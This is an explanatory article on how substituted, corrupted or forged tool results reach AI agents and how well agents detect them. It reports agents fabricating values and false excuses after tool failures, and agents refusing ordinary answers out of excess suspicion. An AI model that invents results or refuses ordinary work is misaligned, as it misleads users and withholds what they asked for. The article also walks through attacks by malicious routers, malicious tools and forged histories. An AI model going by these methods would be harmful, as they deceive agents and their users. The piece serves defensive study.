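# Fabricated and substituted tool results in AI agents

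## How do tool results reach an AI agent, and what can replace them on the way?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and read what they return. A tool may be a web search, a database query, a shell command or a program that sends email. The model writes text to request a tool, and other software runs the tool and returns more text, called the tool result, which the model takes as information about the world. The result is usually what the tool produced, but sometimes a tester has replaced the tool with a stand-in, a security filter has blanked out part of the answer, a cache has supplied an outdated figure, or someone with access to the connection has changed a number.

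Most of these replacements have routine, legitimate causes. Engineers replace tool results to test an agent without sending real emails, for example, or to keep passwords out of a transcript. But the agent often has the same evidence whether a result is real or not, and it uses that result to write reports, change files and answer users.

### One call, from request to answer

Suppose a user asks an agent for a company's third-quarter revenue, and the agent's only tool is a database query. The developer has already given the model the tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema (a formal list of the arguments it accepts). Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the steps that follow.

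1. The developer's software sends the model the user's question and the tool descriptions.
2. The model replies with a structured request that holds the tool's name and its arguments, here a query that adds up the quarter's sales. A marker on the reply shows that the model has stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The software takes out the arguments, runs the query and gets a number back, say 4,182,300.
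4. It writes the number into a block of text and sends the model a new request, which contains the original question, the model's own reply and the result.
5. The model reads all of this and either asks for another tool or answers that revenue was about 4.18 million.

The harness is the software around the model that executes the tool calls in these steps and builds the text the model receives next. The model receives only the schema the developer wrote and the result the developer's code returned, and has no direct access to the database.

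Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes the interface between harness and model as stateless, so the caller sends the full conversation with every request. The harness holds this message history, and nothing stops it from editing the history between requests. Anthropic states that earlier turns under Claude's name need not have come from Claude, and that developers may write synthetic ones. A tool result in the history consists of content, an identifier that pairs it with the call, and an optional error flag. The identifier does not show who produced the result.

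The sample code in the same primer illustrates this. It defines a weather tool, which the model calls for Paris. The code returns 72 degrees Fahrenheit as the current temperature, a value the programmer set in a variable, without contacting a weather service. This is a sensible shortcut for documentation, but the model receives the same text it would if a real weather service had reported 72 degrees.

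Labels also do little to show where a tool result came from. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that Claude's interface puts tool results in messages labeled as the user's, while some other providers have a separate role for tools. In both designs the caller writes the label, so the caller can put it on any text.

Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers and feeds their output to the model before the developer's software receives anything. The provider then supplies the result instead of the developer. But by Anthropic's account, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves, so the model usually receives text without proof of its origin. Signed receipts and attested routers are attempts to supply that proof.

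### What counts as a substituted result

A substituted result is a tool result that differs from what the called tool produced for that call, or that stands in for the output of a tool that never ran. For example, the database returns 4,182,300 but the model receives 4,812,300, or the harness skips the database and generates a number itself. A corrupted result is a substituted result in which a change to part of a genuine result leaves it false but well formed. The number with two swapped digits is a corrupted result because it is wrong but still has the right type and a plausible size.

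Under this definition, a result can be substituted whatever the motive. A filter that replaces a customer's address with "address removed" produces a substituted result, just as a forger does. A false result is still genuine if the model reads exactly what the tool produced, as happens when the database holds a wrong entry or the tool's author designed the tool to return false information. This distinction doesn't help the agent, but it helps anyone who investigates afterwards, because a copy of the tool's raw output will reveal a substitution but not a tool designed to deceive.

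Models also invent results. A model may state a revenue figure without querying anything, or claim to have run a query it never requested. The false text then originates in the model's own output, and the harness's record shows no matching call. With a substituted result, the record shows a proper call and an answer to it, and the model has done nothing wrong up to that point. The distinction is slightly less clear for simulated tools, because a language model invents those results too, though not the model that made the call.

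The other related problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as an email that tells the agent to forward the user's files. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to attribution confusion, meaning that the agent cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in the data. A tool result with two swapped digits contains no instruction, so the agent still follows the user's instructions but goes wrong because it takes a false fact as true.

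Qu and colleagues do recognise that content can mislead an agent without instructing it, and they define a property against this, which they call judgment integrity. Let *q* be the user's query, *d* the untrusted data that the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the decision it reaches. An attacker adds some content δ to the data. If δ is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of a correct reasoner, then the decision should not move:

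*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Their example is a scientific paper that includes self-praise to sway an automated reviewer. The praise doesn't change the paper's contribution, so it shouldn't change the score. The condition doesn't cover a corrupted revenue figure, because the figure is relevant to the task. A correct reasoner who read 4,812,300 would report 4,812,300, so an agent could fully satisfy judgment integrity and still pass on the false total.

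Another of their properties, tool integrity, comes closer to covering fabricated results. It confines each component to its documented behaviour, and a query tool that returns made-up totals presumably violates its documentation. But the violations they list are hidden side effects, such as reading unrelated files or contacting undeclared servers. The property also applies only to tools, so it would not cover a filter or cache that altered a result after the tool had correctly produced it. Existing defences have this gap too. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL, which derives the agent's sequence of tool calls from the user's trusted request alone, with full protection against injected instructions. They also note that CaMeL assumes tools are trustworthy, and that content containing no instructions can still distort the model's assessment.

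### Stand-ins for tools that never run

The most thorough replacement is a simulated tool, a stand-in (often another language model) that invents a plausible result instead of executing the call. Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* describes one such system. Strands Agents is an open-source framework from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building agents. The developer writes an ordinary function with a name, a description and typed arguments, and marks it for simulation. The framework copies the name, description and types but never executes the function's body. When the agent calls the tool, a wrapper gives a second language model a prompt containing the permitted inputs, the required shape of the output, the arguments of this call and what has happened so far. The second model writes an answer, the framework checks that it has the required shape, and the agent receives it as the tool's result.

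Invented results have to agree with each other, or the agent will soon meet a contradiction. The framework therefore keeps a record of earlier calls and lets related tools share it. In the documentation's example, a heating controller and a room sensor share a description of a room at 68 degrees, so the sensor can report changes the controller makes. By default the record holds only the last 20 calls, so in a long test the simulator can lose access to its early results.

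Developers have good reasons to simulate tools. The real tool may need live infrastructure or may not exist yet. A test of a refund agent should not pay out refunds, and a tester who wants to see how an agent handles an odd response needs a way to produce one. Simulation also helps in training, where an agent may make far more calls than a real service would allow. Strands Agents also suggests computing summary statistics from a real sales table and giving them to the simulator as background, so that it can produce realistic figures without access to the data. For the revenue question, the agent would then get a total of about the right size that nobody had looked up in the company's records.

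The agent sees a tool with a normal name and description, and results in the expected format. In the documentation's examples, the agent's instructions describe it as a customer service assistant or a heating control assistant and do not mention simulation. A developer could add a line about the simulation, but this might change the behaviour under test, since models sometimes remark that their surroundings look simulated.

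Dry runs are a milder kind of substitution. Many programs have a mode that reports what a command would do without doing it. The result isn't misleading if the model asks for that mode or if the output makes clear that nothing happened. It becomes misleading when the harness turns the mode on without being asked and the output looks like that of a real run, for example "3 records deleted" when all three records still exist.

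Something similar happens by accident with actions that take time. An email service accepts a message into a queue and confirms receipt, and the code around the tool turns the confirmation into "success". The message may be sent an hour later, bounce, or stay in the queue forever. Such a result is a silent error, a wrong or incomplete result with no error message. It is also a substitution if the harness wrote "success" in place of the tool's "queued". If the tool itself returned "success", the result is genuine but misleading.

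Harnesses can instead mark unfinished calls as unfinished. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes how an operator can defer a tool call to collect input from a person first. The call does not execute, and it stays in the transcript as pending, without an invented result. If the tool is unavailable when the session resumes and the operator drops the call, the model receives an error as the result. The agent may still fail at its task, but it does not continue from a false report that the call succeeded.

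### Changes between the tool and the transcript

After a tool returns a real result, the harness can still alter it, usually through a hook, which is developer's code that runs automatically at a fixed point in the loop. In Claude Code, a hook that runs after a tool call receives both the arguments and the tool's actual response. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Hooks*, since May 2026 such a hook can replace the output of any tool before the model reads it. Earlier, it could do so only for tools connected through MCP, a common protocol for connecting external tools to agents. The same guide lists a newer hook that can transform or hide the model's own text as the program displays it, so the user may also see something different from what the model wrote.

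Hooks that run before a tool call can cause a less obvious kind of substitution by changing the call's arguments. In Claude Code, the hook's version replaces the model's entire input, and the tool runs on that. Suppose the model submits a query for total revenue and a hook narrows it to one region for data protection. The database returns the correct figure for that region, but nothing in the figure shows that the query was changed. The hook's author can optionally attach a note that the model will see next to the result.

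Blocking is more transparent, because when a Claude Code hook refuses a call, the model gets an error with the hook's message and an indication of which hook raised it. Classmethod's *I tried out the Interventions feature of Strands Agents* shows a similar range of options in Strands, where a handler may let an event proceed, deny it, return it to the model with feedback, pause for a human or rewrite its content. Only rewriting changes the event's content, and it can do so without leaving any sign the model could detect.

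Security is the usual reason to intervene after a tool has run. AWS recommends on its security blog that developers defend against prompt injection by checking what a tool returns, especially outside content such as web pages, and replacing offending content with a block message. Redaction filters also run at this point, removing passwords or personal data before the model can repeat them.

Even a truthful block message can mislead an agent, as a bug report on Archestra shows. Archestra's software applies policies to an agent's tool calls and, separately, to their results. In the reported case, the policy let the agent create an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, but withheld the result. The code quoted in the discussion replaces the result with a short text saying that a policy has blocked the content. The model took this to mean that the action had been blocked and told the user, "The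 GitHub tool call was blocked by policy, so the issue wasn't created." In fact, the issue had been created. The reporter proposed including with the block message whether the call had completed. A user who believes the agent may request the issue again and create a duplicate. If the action were a payment, the same mistake could lead the user to pay twice.

The harness may also shorten a result that is too long for the model to read at once, such as a query result with fifty thousand rows. It can cut the result off at a set limit, or save it to a file and give the model the file's location with a short preview. The model then sees accurate but incomplete data, and an agent that adds up only the visible rows will report a total that is too low. A notice that something is missing makes such errors much less likely, as does the agent's willingness to open the file, but either can fail.

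During a long task, the harness may also use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary so that the agent can continue. The model then no longer sees the original results, only the summary. The summariser's instructions can affect how accurate that summary is. The default instructions in Strands Agents' *strands.agent.conversation_manager.summarizing_conversation_manager* include the line "You MUST NOT assume tool executions failed unless otherwise stated." This is a reasonable guard against invented failures, but it also means that an action that failed without an error message will probably enter the summary as one that took place.

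The last mundane cause is caching. To save time or money, software stores the answer to one call and returns it for later calls that look the same. If the books have changed since the first call, the agent gets an old total. If the cache ignores a detail of the query, such as the customer or the year, the agent can get the total for the wrong one. Both answers came from the right tool and were correct for the call that first produced them. They are also in the right format, so a format check will pass them.

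### Hands outside the harness

The developer controls, at least in principle, every point of replacement described so far. Some agents also send requests through an API router, an intermediary service that the developer does not control. It takes requests from the harness and forwards them to one of several model providers. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, list the attractions: one place for access keys, easy switching between models, lower cost, and a fallback when a provider is down. They count over 240 million downloads of the container image of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router.

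The router can read and alter traffic despite encryption. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the encrypted connection from the client and opens a second one to the provider, so during each request it holds everything in readable form, including every tool input and output. It can alter the model's tool call before it reaches the harness, which then executes the altered call and returns its real output. It can also alter the tool result before it reaches the model. Because the harness resends the whole history with each request, an old result passes through the router again at every later step.

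There is evidence that some routers steal secrets from requests to the model and rewrite its responses. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid and eight free routers injected malicious code. Two routers delayed their attacks until certain conditions were met, 17 touched access credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers had set up. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, three of the study's four classes of attack rewrite tool calls and the fourth steals secrets. None of the four involves feeding the model false tool results. These routers already have the access needed to do that, but the study's measurements do not show that any of them does.

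Fu and colleagues tested how such rewriting affects agents. They ran four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) behind their own router with 400 prepared injections at four levels of subtlety. The crudest replaces the model's response with another, and the subtler ones also adjust the accompanying explanation to fit the altered action. Without added protection, the agents' defence success rate was 0% at every level. Fu and colleagues rightly distinguish this from prompt injection, which works by influencing what the model writes, whereas the router changes the text after a well-behaved model has finished. The agent then reads the genuine output of a command that its model never wrote.

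Liu and colleagues tried client-side defences, including anomaly screening and logging. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), a paper on having providers sign their responses, points out that these defences do not authenticate a response's origin, so a rewritten response in a valid format still passes. That paper and Xie and colleagues both conclude from this that proof of origin has to come from something other than how the text looks.

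Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report less alarming results in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 routers, which they call relays, and screened 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup requests, but could not confirm any injection. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, but none did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than the official service did for identical requests. These routers may have added text to the model's input or only counted tokens differently, and the method cannot show which.

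The two surveys do not contradict each other, because they sampled different services. Wu and colleagues chose services with an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, while Liu and colleagues used online marketplaces and free community offerings. The later study also sent only single requests and executed nothing, which, according to the paper, may miss attacks triggered only by tools, credentials or a long session. Nine of 428 routers is about 2%, but that rate is a poor estimate for any other collection. A developer who connects directly to a model provider does not face this risk.

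A tool's own provider can be dishonest too. Agents increasingly use tools that strangers have written and uploaded to public directories. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts one directory at more than 20,000 tools and another at more than 934,000. It sorts the harm from malicious tools into 13 behaviours, such as stealing credentials, deleting files and hijacking computing power, and reports that existing scanners miss many malicious tools and flag many harmless ones. Returning a false result is not one of the 13. The nearest is injecting false records into the agent's memory or knowledge base, after which a retrieval tool will return false information even when it works correctly. The omission is probably a matter of emphasis, since an attacker gains more from a password than from a wrong revenue total, but it means that tools that return false results have been studied less than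 tools that steal.

Finally, someone can write a false result directly into the history. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that an agent treats its history as trusted input, so a tool-result block that the application did not produce can misrepresent what a tool returned and steer the model's next step. An application is exposed to this when it accepts past messages from outside, for example from a browser that sends back the conversation so far or a store that others can write to. The document recommends building the history only from what the application itself has produced.

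The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that researchers had found related flaws in how agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel handled forged tool calls and forged approvals. The software accepted data as authorised because it was formatted as a tool call, and in several cases the model never ran. AWS now rejects calls that a caller supplies to its managed service. Google checks an approval against the original call, and Vercel requires a one-time authorisation tied to something the model requested. The public notices do not address whether anyone had exploited the flaws before the repairs. These repairs all protect the path from the model to the tool. On the return path, Strands Agents says that its suggested clean-up for untrusted histories still lets forged results elsewhere in the history reach the model.

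The table shows what evidence each kind of replacement leaves when nobody has taken extra steps to disclose it. When a router makes the replacement, the client's log can mislead anyone who checks it, because it holds the correct figure while the model has read a different one.

| Kind of replacement | Does the model learn of it? | Does the user learn of it? | Does a log keep the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
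| Simulated tool | No, unless the developer adds a notice | The tester knows; anyone who only reads the output may not | No original exists; the simulator records the invented result |
| Dry run | Only if the output says so | Only if the agent passes it on | No real run exists to record |
| "Success" for a queued or skipped action | No | No, until the action fails to appear | The queue or service may record the true outcome |
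| Hook that changes the call | Only if the hook adds a note | Only if the harness shows the changed call | A log may hold both versions of the call; the intended call has no result |
| Hook, guardrail or filter that changes the result | Yes with a block message or visible redaction; no with a silent rewrite | Only if the agent reports it, and it may report it wrongly | Only if the hook or the harness saves it |
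| Truncation | Only if the harness marks the cut | Rarely | Only if the harness saves the full text |
| File returned as a pointer | Yes | Rarely | Yes, in the file, for as long as it exists |
| Compaction | It sees a summary in place of the results | Depends on the program | Only if the harness archives the full transcript |
| Stale or mismatched cache entry | No | No | No fresh result exists; a log may show that the cache answered |
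| Router that changes the result | No | No | Yes, in the client's log |
| Malicious tool that lies | No | No | The log faithfully keeps the lie |
| Forged history | No | No | Only if the application keeps its own protected copy |

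## Can an agent tell a substituted result from a genuine one?

Most of the replacements in the table above reach the model without any notice. The model then has to detect them from the text alone, and any model's ability to do this is limited.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text in its context. If a genuine result and a substituted one put the same text into the context, the model computes the same probabilities in both cases, so it is equally likely to object to either. Better training or longer reasoning doesn't change this, because the reasoning also starts from the same text.

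This also applies when the substituted figure is wrong. In the revenue query, the database returns 4,182,300, but the model receives 4,812,300 and never sees the original. It has to decide whether the company earned 4,812,300 and the connection passed the figure on unchanged, or the company earned 4,182,300 and something swapped two digits, but it reads 4,812,300 in both cases.

A model can do better when substituted results tend to look different from genuine ones. Take all the cases that look alike to the agent before the result arrives. Let *G*(*r*) be the probability that a genuine tool returns the text *r* in such a case, *S*(*r*) the probability that a substitute does, and *f*(*r*) the probability that the agent flags *r* as suspicious. The agent's detection rate is *D* = Σ *S*(*r*) *f*(*r*) and its false-alarm rate is *F* = Σ *G*(*r*) *f*(*r*), with both sums over all possible texts.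 By a standard result in statistics,

*D* − *F* ≤ ½ Σ |*S*(*r*) − *G*(*r*)|

The right-hand side is 1 if the genuine tool and the substitute never produce the same text, and 0 if each text is as likely to come from one as from the other. If a simulator gives the quarter's revenue as a vague word instead of a figure, the bound is near 1, and a good agent can catch nearly everything the simulator produces. If a simulator works from the real table's summary statistics, the bound may be close to 0. The agent can then raise its detection rate only by raising its false-alarm rate about as much.

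### What an agent can check a result against

Some false results conflict with information the agent has or can work out. Arithmetic is the easiest to check, because the model can redo the calculation. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a study of how models combine outside evidence with the answer they already favour, gives the example of a faulty calculator that returns 137 instead of 127 for 4 × 28 + 15. Checking only the last digit would catch 138 but not 137, so the model has to redo the whole calculation. The model can also check well-known facts from before the end of its training. It has much less information about last week's news, and it can judge only roughly whether a private account balance is normal.

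The same paper works out how far an ideal reasoner should trust a result. Suppose a tool is right with probability ρ and reports the value *v*. Let ν be the share of its errors that take the form *v* when the truth is *y*. The report should then multiply the odds of *v* against *y* by

ρ / ((1 − ρ) ν)

For a tool that is right 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong values, this factor is 99,000. If half of its errors in this situation are the value *v*, the factor is only 198. An agent therefore needs to know both how often errors occur and which ones to expect, and it generally knows neither when dealing with a deliberate forger. Real models also give their prior views too little weight. In arithmetic tests on nine models, Kawada and Kellis estimated that the models gave their own initial view a weight between 0.20 and 0.65, compared with 1 for an ideal reasoner.

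An agent can also check whether a result is internally consistent. A total may not match its rows, or a car's fuel level may exceed the size of its tank. A single number can't be checked this way. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, describe a catalogue service that receives a query with two conditions, ignores the one with a misspelled name, and returns a count for the other. The response is well formed and carries a success code. Of 15 public research services they probed, 10 did this for at least one plausible wrong name, with counts up to 691 times too large. These are silent errors, not substitutions, but a substituted count would be just as hard for the agent to detect.

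Further queries can expose the error. Suppose a catalogue holds 300 human samples, of which 40 are liver samples. The counts for human liver samples and for human samples from other organs should add up to the count for all human samples (40 + 260 = 300). A service that ignores the organ returns 300 for all three queries, and 300 + 300 does not equal 300. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses any fault that keeps the three answers consistent, as well as a service that deliberately returns consistent false counts to pass the check.

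An agent can check more facts with a second source, provided that it is independent of the first. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools while leaving the underlying tables intact. In their opening example, a tool attributes revenue of $450,000 to Store A when it belongs to Store B. The amount is correct, so a plausibility check would miss the error, but rereading the table's rows would reveal it. In a controlled test on three public tables, agents that tried again with clean evidence were right 48 times out of 48, while those whose second look went through the same corruption were right in none of 48. In a separate set of 1,572 runs, there were 101 in which the agent checked a false result and adopted it anyway. In 78 of these, every relevant check had itself returned corrupted data.

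The private balance is hard to check with any of these methods. The agent could add up the transactions, but they probably come from the same bank through the same connection. Unless the user knows the figure, the agent needs proof from outside the text, such as a signature from the bank's server that the harness can verify. The signature would only prove where the balance came from, so it would still be valid if the bank's own records were wrong.

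### Why most alarms would be false

When substitutions are rare, most of the results an agent flags can be genuine, even if it detects substitutes fairly well. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool results, 100 of which are substitutes, and flags 80% of the substitutes and 5% of the genuine results. It then flags 80 substitutes and 495 genuine results, so only about 14% of the flagged results are substitutes.

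An agent that stopped at every suspicion would stop 575 times, 495 of them needlessly, and would still miss 20 substituted results. This policy is worthwhile only if acting on a false result does more than about six times as much harm as a needless stop (495 divided by 80). That may well be true of a bank transfer, but probably not of a restaurant search. False alarms also become more likely over long tasks. If they occur independently, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one, even when every result is genuine. It makes more sense for the agent to respond to a mild suspicion with a quick check, such as a second query, and to stop only before actions that it can't undo.

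The rates in this example are invented, but measured rates are no better. Dip and colleagues gave a language model the tool results and the answers to their extra consistency queries, and had it judge the results. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the runs without one. If 1% of runs had a fault, fewer than 6% of its flags would be correct.

Dip and colleagues also observed what looks like excessive suspicion in practice. When they told three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers under faults fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. They suggest that the models mostly refused to give a number, though outsiders can't confirm this because the logs are not public. If faults are rare, the check does far more harm than good, since the agent fails at most of its ordinary work to avoid an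 occasional error.

### The broken calculator

Before agents were widely used, researchers were already testing whether models doubt their tools. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave 300 short equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), to five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each equation came with the output of a broken calculator, which replaced a digit, added or dropped digits, or flipped the sign, and gave no error message. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification, and their accuracy fell as much as 47% below what they achieved with no calculator.

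Sun and colleagues then added warnings to the prompt. One was a disclaimer that the tool can give incorrect answers, with a request to verify them. Another added a confidence score for the calculator's output, and a third was a checklist covering the sign, magnitude, last digit and remaining digits. With the disclaimer, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it wrote out its reasoning, while accuracy rose from 60% to 84% for Cohere's Command-R+ and from 86% to 89% for GPT-4.

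The disclaimer is the fairest of these tests. The confidence score came from comparing the calculator's output with the true answer, which an agent in real use doesn't have, and the checklist named exactly the kinds of error the researchers had planted.

In a follow-up, the models only had to accept or reject an output, and half of the outputs were correct. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% of cases correctly without any warning. The smaller models mostly accepted too many incorrect outputs, and when warned, they rejected many correct ones instead. Writing out the reasoning did not always help, because models sometimes miscopied the equation and then rejected a correct answer.

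Whether models rejected a result depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error, and the rejection rate dropped sharply for answers above a million. Models caught errors more easily in problems they could solve, but the larger models caught most errors even in problems they had failed, presumably because some wrong answers are easy to rule out without knowing the right one.

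Outside arithmetic, the results were weaker. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to judge the object detector and the action planner of a simulated household robot. The best F1 scores were between 60 and 69 out of 100. Both missed errors and false alarms lower an F1 score.

### Failures with and without an error message

The calculator study showed the model a single output, with warnings that encouraged doubt. An agent in the middle of a job has a plan to follow and usually gets no such warning. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), a study from October, tested this harder case with 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. It used six models, pairing an ordinary variant with a reasoning variant, which works through a problem at length before it answers, from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

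Apart from the fault-free trials, each trial was set up to include one of four faults:

- a timeout error;
- a tool that had disappeared, with a message that it was unavailable;
- a renamed parameter, so that the call failed with an "unknown argument" error;
- silent corruption, in which the call succeeded but a number moved by 20 to 60 percent, a list lost an item, or a field changed.

A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on what the agent wrote next. Kraishan also coded 92 of the trials by hand, and the model's judgments matched the hand coding in 85.9% of them.

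Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, and the rates for the three kinds of error were within a percentage point of each other. They reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with silent corruption, but also in 26.8% of trials without a fault, where the call in question had succeeded. Agents were therefore only about 2.2 times as likely to object to a corrupted result as to a good one. If 1% of results were substituted, as in the earlier example, about 2% of such objections would be correct.

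Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel, not to the content a tool returns. That is slightly too strong, because 58.8% is well above 26.8% and only the content can explain the difference. But other experiments support a similar conclusion. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tool results that could not answer the question. The models never invented a value or a false excuse when the result carried an error status, but did so in up to 45.3% of responses when it carried an "ok" status with an unusable value.

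Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, varied only the content of the failure and kept its place in the task fixed. Agents asserted wrong or unsupported values in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. In one case, a file read returned only half the rows, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as total revenue, when the correct total was 48,750. In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once, which suggests that they mostly saw no reason to doubt the data.

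In Kraishan's trials, reasoning variants detected faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both recovered at about the same rate. The drop in detection was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points. For Claude, the drop depended on the statistical model used, and for DeepSeek it was within the range of chance.

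Three pairs are too few for a general claim about reasoning, and some evidence suggests that reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out any reasoning, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, with an increase for every model. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that the thinking versions of two Qwen models adopted false results less often than the non-thinking versions.

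The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Kraishan counts a fault as missed if the agent notices it but doesn't mention it, which could penalise models that do some of their checking before they write a reply. The other two studies looked at final answers. It is also possible that reasoning helps a model find another way forward more than it helps it question a number, which is roughly how Kraishan reads the result.

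Kraishan also tested a prompt instruction similar to the earlier disclaimer, telling a pair of Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary variant and 2.5 for the reasoning variant, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. The test covered only one instruction and one model family, so it doesn't overturn the calculator study, but it suggests that a general instruction is less effective once an agent is carrying out a plan.

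Agents that noticed a fault recovered in 55.6% of trials, and agents that didn't recovered in 55.7%. This comparison mixes easy and hard faults. With the type of fault held fixed, noticing was associated with better recovery, though the link weakened when Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. Recovery here means that the files, orders or bookings ended up as they did in a fault-free run, so an agent could recover and still tell the user a false number.

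### A signal inside the model

An agent's text may not show everything the model has registered. Yang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in three models, Qwen3-30B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models solved arithmetic problems by running code, and in some runs the researchers changed the numbers in the output. They recorded each model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, right after it read the first tool result. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these values, to tell the corrupted runs from the correct ones. They tested it only on runs of problems that were not in its training data.

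The probes scored an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.997 for Qwen, 1.000 for Gemma and 0.993 for GPT-OSS. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen corrupted run higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on how common corruption is, and it doesn't set a threshold for raising an alarm. A working detector would need a threshold, and if corruption were rare, many of its alarms could be false even with a low false-positive rate.

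Because the probes used only runs in which the model had accepted the value it was given, they show that activations differed between true and false results even when the model reported the false one. Even when the thinking versions of Qwen adopted a false code output, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of runs for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger, and often contained the correct value.

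Kawada and Kellis found that a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use when it answers. In a Llama model, they could read from the activations whether the model had verified a proposed answer, but pushing the activations along the corresponding direction had almost no effect on its decision. The same kind of push did change the decision in a Gemma model. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked about it alone still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when it appeared as evidence. Yang and colleagues had mixed results when they tried steering their models' activations to reduce reliance on false outputs.

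It is also unclear what the probes detected. The three models could solve between 66% and 85% of these problems without a tool, so they could often form their own expectation of the answer. The corruption reversed the sign on half of the problems, and the largest errors were about a hundredfold, so a probe may partly have picked up numbers that looked odd next to the expression.

A model can't recognize a forged customer balance from the amount alone, because it can't predict the balance precisely enough for a false amount to stand out, and a forger can choose an ordinary one. A probe that reads the model's activations has the same limit, because the activations, like the model's answer, are computed from the text in the context. If a forged balance and a genuine one give the model the same text, the activations are also the same, and any probe would give both the same score.

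## How often does an agent accept a false result?

An agent is most likely to reject a false result when it contradicts something the model already knows. Yang and colleagues, who also trained the probes, measured how often agents accept false results, both overall and on questions they can answer correctly on their own. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a code executor. The agents called these tools freely, and the researchers altered only the results the tools returned.

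### Three tools and seven kinds of false result

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which false content from a tool result appears in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. Yang and colleagues selected those questions by asking the model each one three times with no tool and keeping those it answered correctly at least twice.

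The web search test used 418 questions from FreshQA, a collection of factual questions sorted by how quickly their answers change. The agent wrote its own queries and received up to five results for each. Before the agent read the results, another language model rewrote them to support a false answer that the researchers had chosen. There were three versions of the false answer. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible version was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The second was "11", the correct answer to a different question in the collection, and the third was Teslan Fengrave, who does not exist. For questions about numbers and dates, the third version was an absurd value instead of an invented name, such as 54543 for the year 1971.

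In the sub-agent test, the agent was asked to summarise three documents at a time. For each document it could call a sub-agent, which returned a stored five-sentence summary but never the document itself. There were 45 documents: 15 well-known papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels, and 15 papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Some corrupted summaries replaced a headline claim with a false one. In the false summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind current language models, the Transformer used convolution instead of attention. Others kept every true claim and added a false one, for example that the paper shows the Transformer can summarise documents well.

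The code executor test had 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The agent wrote a program, the harness ran it, and then the harness multiplied every number in the output by a factor fixed for that problem. If *o* is the true output and *p* sets the size of the error, the agent received one of these values:

*o*′ = ± *o* × (1 + *p*/100) or *o*′ = ± *o* ÷ (1 + *p*/100)

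With *p* = 25, a true output of 200 becomes 250, 160, −250 or −160. The four variants were equally common. *p* ranged from 1 to 100 for plausible errors and from 101 to 10,000 for large ones. The researchers drew *p* on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the plausible errors had a *p* below 10.

A fixed rule graded the arithmetic answers, and a language model graded the rest. The model's judgments of whether the agent had adopted the false result matched those of human annotators for 98.5% of 200 search answers and 94.4% of 126 summaries.

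### What the agents accepted

The table gives Yang and colleagues' averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | False result | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible (a former chancellor as the current one) | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
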